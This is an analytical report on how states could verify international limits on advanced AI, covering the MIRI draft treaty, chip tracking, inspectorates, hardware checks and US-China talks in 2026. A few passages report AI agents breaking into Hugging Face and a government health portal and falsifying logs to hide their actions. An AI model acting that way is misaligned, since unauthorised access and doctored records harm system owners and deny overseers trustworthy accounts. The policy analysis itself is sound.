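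A government could respond by limiting a secret project to a small group of carefully vetted and closely watched people. It might also need fewer people as AI systems take over more programming and research. Baker and colleagues expect that managers and building maintenance workers, among others, would remain, but a maintenance worker may know how much power a hall uses without knowing what the chips are doing. For these reasons they call the effectiveness of intelligence "unclear". Sources can also be mistaken or dishonest, as inspectors found when they checked American and British claims about Iraq in 2003. Those inspectors could visit the sites, but an analyst without similar access to a data centre could only compare one secret report with another.

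Verifying rules about research would depend almost entirely on insiders and interception. A new training method may begin as an idea that a few people test on a modest number of chips, which need not change a building or its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart chose to study limits on large training runs partly because nobody yet knows how to sort future AI development into dangerous and safe kinds. They use the size of a run as a proxy for danger but acknowledge that it is a poor one, since a developer can also make an existing model more dangerous with further training that needs far less compute.

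If a rule required safety tests, an informant could report that a laboratory had tested its model, and a stolen document could give the score. Neither would prove that the laboratory had tested the version it later used, or that the test could have revealed the danger in question. A foreign government would need some form of access to the model to find that out.

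## Would intelligence monitoring of AI recreate the old inequality?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but a government that wants to know what its owner trains there needs interception, informants or access to the building. Most parties to Cold War treaties depended on a superpower for hidden evidence of this kind. The case for expecting the same with AI has four premises and a conclusion:

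1. Pictures from outside cannot settle whether a state is complying with limits on AI.
2. The remaining evidence comes mainly from signals intelligence, informants and control of technology.
3. The United States and China hold most of these sources.
4. They will not fully share what they learn.
5. Other states would therefore have to trust one of the two.

No government has signed such limits, so nobody can test this reasoning against experience. The best substitute is a draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary on each. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human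 extinction, and they want states to halt its development, possibly for decades. They admit that governments lack the political will for this, but drafting the agreement required them to decide who would collect each kind of evidence and who would see it.

### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a building declared to a new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body.

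Article VIII would also restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, training outside monitored buildings, the manufacture of AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Scher and colleagues include training methods because developers could otherwise reach the same ability with ever fewer operations. They include chip designs because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to let governments allow under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

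These rules would place duties on every member. If a company in one country hired someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible for stopping prohibited work. Each member would also have to search for chips on its territory and penalise researchers who broke the rules. A smaller state that did all this would want to know whether the United States and China were doing it too.

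### Are pictures from outside enough?

If a secret run of 10²⁶ operations needs 29,000 H100 chips, a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 290, running for 100 days. They would draw about 400 kilowatts, roughly the electricity that 370 American homes use. Scher and colleagues assume that developers calculate with less precise numbers, which lets each H100 do more operations per second. They estimate that 100 of these chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 117 days and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days.

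They also rated how useful different methods would be to foreign governments looking for hidden groups of chips. The table gives some of their ratings. A dash means they did not count the method as useful at that size. The last column, added here, shows how a smaller state might obtain the evidence.

| Method | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips | How a smaller state might obtain the evidence |
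|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | Buy them |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | – | – | Study power lines in pictures, or ask the host for data |
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Ask the manufacturers or their governments |
| Watching the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Use its own police and customs, mostly at home |
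| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Wait for one to come forward |
| Interviews and other human sources | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Recruit its own sources |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Request one, which the United States and China must both approve |

These ratings are the authors' untested judgements, but they are consistent with the studies of real data centres, which found that pictures work well only for big sites. A violation at the draft's limit could fit in one room of an ordinary building.

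One objection to the first premise is that governments could choose a higher limit. If they restricted only the very largest training runs, commercial satellite images would be much more useful, although satellites could not observe research under any limit. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because a high limit would soon be out of date as training methods improved.

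### Inspectors or intelligence?

The second premise is weaker than the first. The draft gives inspectors, not spies, the job of checking declared data centres. The inspectors could work there continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power and network traffic. The technical body could also rerun a declared calculation to see whether it gave the same result. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

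Checking research would depend more on monitoring people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. They propose interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

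An agreement with inspectors would therefore rely less on intelligence than the second premise suggests. SALT I had no inspectors, and an agreement like it would rely on intelligence almost entirely. Even with inspectors, a government that wanted to cheat would probably use an undeclared site, and its rivals would need a tip before they could send anyone to look.

In principle, inspectors could also reduce the inequality between states by collecting evidence on behalf of all members, as IAEA inspectors sometimes have. Whether they do depends on whom they work for and who reads their reports.

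### Who holds the other sources?

The third premise is most plausible for signals intelligence, though the United States and China are not the only states that intercept foreign communications. Russia, Britain and France do too, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand exchange signals intelligence with the United States. These allies would know more about a foreign laboratory than Kenya or Peru would, but their knowledge would depend partly on what the United States chose to share. After the flash of 1979, for example, even British officials could not see everything the Americans had.

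Informants are harder to monopolise. Under Article X of the draft, a whistleblower could report a violation to the technical body or to any member, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese or American engineer who distrusted both governments could go to the Norwegian embassy instead. Norway might then hold better evidence than any other state, but only by luck. Without other sources, it would struggle to tell an honest informant from a planted one.

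Control of technology gives Washington an advantage over every other government, including Beijing. American companies design most AI chips, so the US government can demand their sales records. China can do this only with its own chip makers. Companies in several other countries also supply essential equipment and parts. The sales records are incomplete, however. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is hundreds of times more than a secret training run at the draft's limit would need.

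### What the draft reserves to the United States and China

Article X repeats the ABM Treaty's provisions on national technical means, including the non-interference rule and the ban on deliberate concealment. As in 1972, these provisions give nobody new equipment. But the draft's definition of these means extends well beyond satellites to signals and cyber capabilities. The draft leaves unclear whether a laboratory that kept foreign hackers out of its computers would be interfering with verification. The rule protects only methods consistent with international law, and governments disagree about what the law allows in cyberspace.

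Under the fourth paragraph of Article X, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on their existing intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. No other member would have this right.

Other articles give the two countries further powers. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval, on site, for any training run of more than 10²² operations, wherever it took place. The two governments would interview researchers and could place auditors in organisations, such as a French laboratory, whose work was close to restricted research. French officials might attend the interviews to prevent misconduct, but the reports would go to the agreement's Executive Council, whose first two members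 would be the United States and China.

| Matter | United States and China | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | First members, each with a veto | Might join later; some could attend discussions and see the sensitive information needed for them |
| Data held by the technical body | All of it | "Appropriate information" from the Council when they raise a concern |
| Search for undeclared chips | Take part | Take part, under the technical body's coordination |
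| Large training runs | Approve or refuse every run | Report runs on their own territory |
| Rules on research | Veto over changes | A representative in the division that defines restricted research |
| Tests of new models | Receive the results | May receive a summary |
| Challenge inspections | Both must agree | May request one |
| Amendments | Take effect when both agree | May make recommendations, and attend a conference every three years |

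The Partial Test Ban Treaty gave its parties equal rights, although most lacked the equipment to use them. Under the MIRI draft, the rights would be unequal as well. As a Council member, the United States could veto Brazil's request to inspect an American laboratory, however good Brazil's evidence was. The draft bases these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. The CTBT's council can also approve an inspection over the objections of any one country.

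To make the agreement acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, Article VII would also allow less physical access to their data centres and more automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members may see this as unfair. The article doesn't name any countries, but those with the most military computing would have the most to shield.

Other members would gain some benefits. They could keep and buy AI chips under supervision, which the draft would deny to outsiders, and only Executive Council members would pay for the technical body's regular budget. Any member could also ask another for an explanation and would receive an answer within five days.

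The stakes would be higher than in most arms control treaties because Article XII would let any member, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities if it had "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The paper cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The attacker would have to publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it had targeted, but not its evidence. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. A smaller state might therefore have to accept the bombing of a neighbour without seeing the intelligence behind it.

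### Would the two countries share what they know?

The technical body would depend on members' own information gathering, which Article X calls a key source, but the draft does not oblige any government to share its intelligence. Scher and colleagues thought it would be unprecedented to give an international organisation an intelligence service good enough to reassure governments. They also thought it unnecessary, because states that feared superintelligence would watch one another anyway. They hope national intelligence agencies will share their findings if the organisation can keep them secret.

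The rule against withholding anything makes states less likely to share intelligence with the technical body. Suppose the CIA learned from an intercepted call about a hidden data centre in China. If it told the body, the body would have to tell China, which could then empty the building and look for the leak. The CIA would do better to keep quiet or tell selected allies. China would have the same reason to keep its sources in American laboratories secret, and a smaller state that reported on either country would in effect be reporting to that country.

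Article X requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give all its information to Washington and Beijing. A Chinese engineer who reported a Chinese violation could not know which rule the body would follow. An explicit exception could fix this, but it would have to specify who in the organisation could keep secrets from its two most powerful members.

Intelligence services have always protected their sources and methods, but evidence about AI often contains the inspected party's secrets as well, which is another reason for secrecy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) analyses an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. Daley points out that someone checking such a run might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks were, and how a laboratory organised its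 most valuable work. Better analysis software would let the inspector extract still more from the same data. An inspected country would therefore disclose as little as possible, and its rival, left in doubt, would ask for more.

This strengthens the fourth premise and provides a respectable reason why the draft doesn't send everything to every member. The technical body could see the code and data for a monitored run and ask for copies of the model. If it passed these on to more than a hundred governments, it would spread the knowledge that the agreement is meant to restrict. This argument applies to code and models, but it doesn't explain why other members should have no right to see an inspection's conclusions or a count of the chips that each country had declared.

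### Why the authors chose two leaders

Scher and colleagues justify the special position of the United States and China on practical grounds. Most advanced AI development happens there, so no agreement could work without them. Neither country trusts the other, and Scher and colleagues believe each would insist on verification based on its own analysis. Two parallel efforts would also catch things that one had missed. A small Council could change the limits quickly as the technology advanced. Scher and colleagues let future negotiators decide who else should join, and they expect almost all other states to follow if the two powers lead.

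These are good reasons to give Washington and Beijing independent verification, but not to deny it to others. A third government could receive the same inspection report without slowing any decision. The draft's own view of the danger also supports including other states. The two SALT I agreements limited only the superpowers, so one could argue that only they needed to check compliance. But Article XII of the draft says that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten all parties. If so, Indonesia has as much at stake as China in knowing whether an American laboratory is cheating.

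How much doubt to accept is also a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a seismologist's judgment. The treaty signed that year left underground tests legal. Under the draft, the United States and China would make such choices for everyone, and they might accept weaker checks on each other's military data centres than a country with no such data centres would want.

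### Buildings that anyone can see, evidence that companies hold

Large data centres are easier to observe than most nuclear facilities were, and any government can buy pictures of them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A smaller state can't match that, but it can check some claims about large sites. If the United States said that China was building an enormous undeclared data centre and China denied it, other governments could buy their own images instead of relying on either country's word, as long as satellite companies were willing to sell.

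This narrows the inequality in evidence about the number and size of large sites. It helps little with small sites and hardly at all with showing what the chips are doing. An agreement that limited only the construction of very large data centres would benefit most from it.

Much of the other evidence belongs to private companies. In the nuclear case, the states that made the promises usually owned the missiles and warheads. But AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers keep records of who bought chips, who rented them and how much computing each customer used. Daley expects these companies to carry out much of any agreement, under national laws that would require them to keep tamper-resistant records.

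Private development of AI could help states that lack their own technical means of monitoring in one respect, because companies have reasons to publish things that governments would classify. They announce new data centres to attract investors, and they name the researchers who worked on their models. But each company chooses what to publish, and usually only a government with legal power over it can demand more. Washington has that power over the leading American laboratories, and Beijing has it over the Chinese ones. A foreign government would depend on both the company and the country where it is based for information.

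### What governments know about their own laboratories

The US government may know less about American AI laboratories than it knew about American missiles. The Cold War model assumed that Washington knew what weapons it had and chose how much to tell others. With AI, Washington may first have to ask companies what they have built.

The public evidence for this is limited but consistent. Scher and colleagues recommend immediately setting up a confidential arrangement for AI laboratories to keep government officials informed of every important advance. They also want a government team to assess new models. In 2026, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both the US and Chinese governments would need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious AI incidents before they could reliably warn each other. In The Daily Signal's *US,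 China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and called them "very good partners". Consultation is useful, but it does not by itself let officials discover what a company has left out.

None of this proves that officials are ignorant. Intelligence agencies may know much that they do not discuss, and the Chinese state can put strong pressure on its companies. But a government that certified its own compliance might be repeating what its companies had told it.

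Company records can also be wrong without anyone at the company intending it. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA reports that they tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. An inspector relying on such logs would need another way to check them.

This difference weakens the great powers' position without helping anyone else. Companies hold some of the information that governments once held, and smaller states still have no access to it. A foreign government that trusted an American statement about American AI would also be trusting the company that supplied the facts, and a US administration that wanted its companies to stay ahead would have little reason to check those facts closely. The Carter administration had a similar interest in an innocent explanation for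 the flash of 1979, but its data came from a satellite that the US government owned.

### Would other states have to trust one of the two?

A smaller state could compare what Washington and Beijing said, so the argument's conclusion is too simple. How much the comparison helped would depend on who was accusing whom.

If each said the other was complying, that would be fairly reassuring, because each would have access to the same inspection data and a strong motive to expose the other, as the superpowers did when they watched each other's missiles. It would be less reassuring if both wanted the same exception. They could agree to raise the limit on training runs or to leave military sites alone, and the draft would let them do so without anyone else's consent.

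If the United States accused China and China denied it, other members would be in much the same position as they were over the alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020, except that they would have no recordings from a shared network to examine. China could also veto an inspection of its own territory. A smaller state would then have to choose whom to believe, as the argument predicts.

A smaller state would be most at risk if the two accused it together. Their agreement would be good evidence if each had reached its conclusion independently, but they might also share an interest in keeping a third country from catching up. The accused state could invite inspectors to clear its name, but it would have no right to publish their findings, which would go to the Council, and the Council would decide what other members saw.

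The inequality would therefore differ from the Cold War version. Smaller states could see more for themselves from outside, and would have inspectors on the ground in many countries. But the two leading powers would receive the inspectors' most important findings and decide what others could know. An agreement that relied on intelligence alone, without inspectors, would bring back the Cold War inequality in a worse form, because satellites reveal less about a training run than about a missile silo.

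### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The two governments' talks in 2026 covered warnings, the exchange of good practice and a general principle about military decisions. They have not proposed anything like the MIRI draft.

In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's official summary of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology. Bessent described the American aim more openly, saying that the United States would apply its own best practices and values to AI and then "roll those out to the world", according to The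 Daily Signal. He also doubted that the two countries would be talking about AI if China were ahead.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

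In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange could teach each side how the other tests its models, but it would not show whether a particular model had passed.

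Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He presented this as one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". On the same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin did put a principle about nuclear war into a joint declaration,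 according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

The understanding on military AI would be very hard to check. A satellite can photograph a launcher but cannot show whether an officer made the decision to fire or merely approved a computer's recommendation. To find out, a foreign government would need to see the command software and the orders, which are among an armed force's most closely guarded secrets. Nobody has publicly described a way to do this. Public accounts of the talks up to December 2026 mention no inspections, no exchange of data on chips or training runs, and no rule against interfering with national technical means.

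They also give no role to other states. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after Shenzhen and suggested that no third country was close to the United States and China in AI. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". A third country could still benefit if a warning between Washington and Beijing prevented a crisis, but it would learn about the warning only if one of them chose to pass it on.

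According to VOA, Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, the kind of incident the channel might cover. Triolo thought that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the United States or China was a likely reason for one government to notify the other. No public account of the channel includes a requirement for either government to notify Australia.

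## What could give other states their own evidence about AI?

Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could leave much of the verification to the great powers. If an AI agreement included both the United States and China, such a state might trust them to watch each other, because each would have a strong interest in doing so.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for international oversight of the most advanced AI models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and "enable verification", according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but the United States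 and China did not sign. The call is not binding and does not create an agency.

Four sources could give these governments evidence that does not come from a great power's intelligence service:

| Source | Who controls the data | Who can interpret them | Who could block them | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracking of data centres | Satellite companies and research groups | A small number of analysts, many of them American | A government that asks companies to withhold pictures | Works for large sites |
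| Records in chip-supplying states | Manufacturers, customs offices and export-licensing offices | Officials with help from industry engineers | The companies, their governments or Washington | Records exist, but using them to verify an agreement is only a proposal |
| International inspectorate | The inspectorate | Its staff, and members' own specialists if they may see the data | A state that refuses entry, or a council that votes against a visit | Proposed |
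| Checks built into chips or data centres | The site's owner and whoever runs the tests | Chip engineers and cryptographers | The owner, by refusing the equipment or switching it off | Developers have tested some parts, but not a whole system |

### Public tracking

Epoch AI publishes its method for estimating a data centre's computing power, so another government can buy the same satellite images and repeat the calculation. It could not check a secret American or Chinese estimate this way.

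Public tracking relies heavily on permits and company announcements, so a smaller state would learn more from it about the United States than about China. A group of governments could pay for a more balanced search, with analysts from several countries and satellite images from several suppliers. This would resemble the first stage of the international satellite monitoring agency that France proposed, except that the analysts could buy images instead of asking the superpowers for them.

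Inspectors could also use public tracking to choose which suspect sites to visit, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

### What chip-supplying states could count

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on such chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside these chips, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. Officials and companies in these four places could therefore know, without spying, a good deal about how many AI chips exist.

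The calculation would resemble the IAEA's bookkeeping for plutonium:

chips unaccounted for = chips delivered − chips found at declared sites − chips known to be in storage or scrapped

Comparing records from different suppliers could also point to unreported chips. An H100 chip uses five stacks of memory. If a manufacturer reports making a million H100s but memory companies have delivered 5.5 million stacks for them, the extra 500,000 may be waste or stock, or they may be inside 100,000 unreported chips.

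To learn where the chips went, Baker and colleagues propose checking the locations and owners of a random sample, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. A fairly small sample can be enough. Suppose a country declares 1.5 million chips but has secretly moved 30,000 of them, or 2 per cent, to a hidden site. If inspectors pick *n* chips at random and ask to see them, their chance of finding at least one missing is

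1 − 0.98ⁿ

or about 95 per cent for 150 chips. But chips also go missing for innocent reasons. If owners normally lose track of 1 per cent, inspectors would need a sample of roughly 1,500 to tell that rate reliably from 2 per cent. They would also need serial numbers that are hard to fake, and a register that includes the millions of chips sold before anyone kept one.

Supplier records have other gaps. TSMC knows which company ordered a chip, but not necessarily which data centre received it. Taiwanese companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, so their delivery records could show part of the route, but smugglers and resellers would not appear in them. Chips that China makes for itself would also be missing. However, Chinese factories have relied heavily on Dutch and Japanese machines, so the makers of those machines could estimate how many chips a factory can produce.

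*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends that states start expanding their tracking of AI chips and chip-making equipment now. One state or a small group could begin, and others could join later. The political obstacles are considerable. Japan and South Korea did not sign the September call, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, though the Netherlands did, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so a UN body would need a special arrangement with it, like the one the IAEA has for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear plants.

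All four suppliers also depend on the United States for their defence, and American export rules already apply to foreign factories that use American technology. The suppliers' records would be independent of American intelligence, but American pressure could affect whether they are released. Contracts with customers could also forbid a company from disclosing what it sold and to whom.

### What an inspectorate would owe its members

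An inspectorate could start from declarations. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations report the large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the chips did the reported work, that this work followed the rules, that the same chips did no other large job, and that no large group of chips went unreported. A cheating state would exploit the weakest of these checks, so an excellent system for watching declared data centres would achieve little if nobody could find undeclared ones.

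The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way to obtain some declarations before training begins. A developer would notify its government or an international body of a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before giving access. The board considers this technically feasible but does not assess the politics. A developer could avoid the requirement by renting chips in a country that had not joined the scheme.

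Other members would benefit from these reports only if the inspectorate had a duty to share them. Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a foreign state or an international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on a national regulator or another intermediary. Inspected states will probably prefer indirect verification because it protects their secrets. A smaller state would then receive an international judgement about an American or Chinese regulator's judgement, with little means of checking either. Alternatively, states could send experts to review one another, as governments already do for their controls on money laundering.

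The inspectorate could keep models and code secret but still be required to tell every member how many chips each country has declared, when inspections took place, whether access was refused, and what the inspectors concluded, with their reasons and degree of certainty. An accused state could add its reply.

What a state could learn would also depend on who staffed the verification body. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a verification authority that is a technical body staffed by representatives of "certain signatory countries". A government with no nationals on the staff would have to trust those countries' experts as well as the written report. Military sites would probably remain less open to everyone. *Article VII*, from the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, would have an international agency vary its approach according to how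 sensitive a site was for national security.

Governments have not agreed where such a body would belong. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September call together. Stubb prefers a body like the IAEA within the United Nations but is open to other forms. Støre also hopes that the G7 and G20 groups of large economies will take up the issue, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Most states belong to neither group, so an inspectorate that answered only to those groups could leave them out again.

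Some countries could supply the expertise. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article, proposes that Australia lead work on verification because it has no leading AI laboratory to favour and no advanced programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia hosts 21 facilities of the nuclear test-ban network, the third-highest number of any country. Its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years but is not explicitly tasked with verifying agreements. The article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A team that also included Kenyans, Brazilians and Singaporeans, for example, would be harder to dismiss as working for the United States.

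### Checks inside chips and data centres

To show what a data centre's computers are doing, Harack and colleagues want equipment that lets an owner prove it is following the rules without handing over its secrets. Their method has several steps:

1. The chips, or devices on the cables between them, compute a code from the data, program and model in use. It works like the hashes in the silo proposal, which fix a secret entry without revealing it.
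2. The owner later brings the real data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have inspected and continue to guard.
3. Computers there recalculate the code to confirm that these are the same data.
4. They run tests that both sides have approved, for example to see whether the training run exceeded a limit.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

The result could be as short as "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues suggest that staff might signal it with a flag that observers could see from far outside the facility. Anybody could read the result, but a government would still need to know that the tests measured the right thing and that nobody had tampered with the equipment. A digital signature identifies the chip that signed a record, but the chip's maker could have built in a secret way to forge one. Smaller states would need their own engineers, or others they trusted, to examine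 the equipment before installation and take part in later inspections.

Other states could also host the neutral data centres. Harack and colleagues think a country not strongly aligned with either side would be one of the best choices. They expect hosting to bring little diplomatic or military power, and suggest building several facilities so that no host could threaten to close the only one.

New features inside chips would take years to spread, since manufacturers would have to design them, produce them and replace existing chips. Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion. Existing features may also not be secure. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Separate devices attached to existing machines avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues think companies could design and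 install them in as little as several months of focused work. But Baker and colleagues warn that precise checks might need a device for every chip, or millions of devices in total.

Experts disagree widely about whether checks built into hardware will work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-software group, have tried some of the parts in a pilot of AI safety tests. They used confidential computing, a chip feature that keeps data hidden while processing them. All the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, so it is little evidence of how well the technology would work against a government trying to cheat.

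Other work focuses on equipment that could be installed in existing sites. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could install quickly. The Lowy Institute article suggests voluntary trials in Australia, which has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. In the United States, the think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre.

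### A suspicious member state

Suppose Kenya belongs to an agreement under which members must declare any group of chips more powerful than 10,000 H100s. A Kenyan analyst notices a new building with 40 large cooling units in a remote part of a great power, and the building is not on any list of declared sites.

Kenya could do the first calculation alone. If each unit can remove 1.5 MW of heat and the cooling overhead is 1.2, the building's IT power is

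1.5 MW × 40 ÷ 1.2 = 50 MW

Epoch AI expects an error of a factor of 1.4 either way in its estimates, so the true figure is probably between 36 and 70 MW. Known sites range from about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt to a projected 2,300. Kenya's building could therefore hold from 17,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. Even the lowest figure is above the limit, if the building contains AI chips. It might instead contain ordinary servers or cryptocurrency miners, which also need cooling.

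Older pictures might show the electrical equipment being installed. Kenya could also ask analysts in other countries to repeat its work. A satellite company could refuse to sell to Kenya, as Planet did with pictures of the Middle East in 2026. Kenya would then need another supplier, preferably from a country with no reason to protect the suspected state.

Next, Kenya would have to ask for help. If the building were in the United States, Taiwanese server makers might know whether they had delivered to its owner. If it were in China, Dutch and Japanese officials might say whether Chinese factories could have made enough chips. Any of them could refuse, citing commercial secrecy. If they helped, they might report that 50,000 chips were missing from the suspected country's declared total. That would fit Kenya's suspicion, but in a country with 2 million chips it could also be a bookkeeping error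 of 2.5 per cent.

Kenya could then ask the suspected government for an explanation. Suppose it replied that the building was for weather forecasting. Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs puts 50 MW of AI computing at about $1.9 billion. Baker and colleagues say a similar claim, that a big AI company was using $1 billion of computing for weather simulations, should arouse suspicion. But the government's reply would not prove a violation.

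An inspection could resolve more doubts, but whether Kenya got one would depend largely on the agreement's voting rules. The suspected power could veto an inspection under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but not under the test-ban treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention's rule would suit Kenya best, because an inspection would go ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members voted against it. The suspected power could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

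If inspectors were let in, they could count the chips, compare serial numbers with suppliers' records, and find out within days whether the site was over the limit. The owner might try to empty the building first. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so removing 42,000 chips would mean carrying out nearly 700 tonnes, and frequent satellite pictures might show the lorries. To learn what the chips had been computing, Kenya would still need records from the machines or the owner's cooperation with the neutral data centre.

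If the great power refused, the inspectorate could report the refusal to all members. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation in itself. The next steps on their list are more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties, none of which Kenya could impose alone. But Kenya could show the other members its own pictures, whatever the suppliers had disclosed, and the official record of the refusal. This evidence would give them grounds to act without relying on American or Chinese intelligence, though it would not prove that the chips were there.

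### Secrets, cost and refusal

Companies and armed forces will object that verification could leak their secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that even a site's location or capacity might reveal strategic information. It suggests safeguards such as neutral data centres, confidential computing, and sealed power meters, which measure electricity without recording any of the data being processed. It warns that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

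Human inspectors pose another risk because their memories can't be wiped like a computer's. Harack and colleagues consider banning them from jobs with governments and AI companies for some years afterwards. They also mention making inspectors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases. For armed forces, they propose small data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, its owner would move it to a secret place, and sensors would keep reporting on it without revealing its location. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because an adversary might find the container by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the sensors' reaction.

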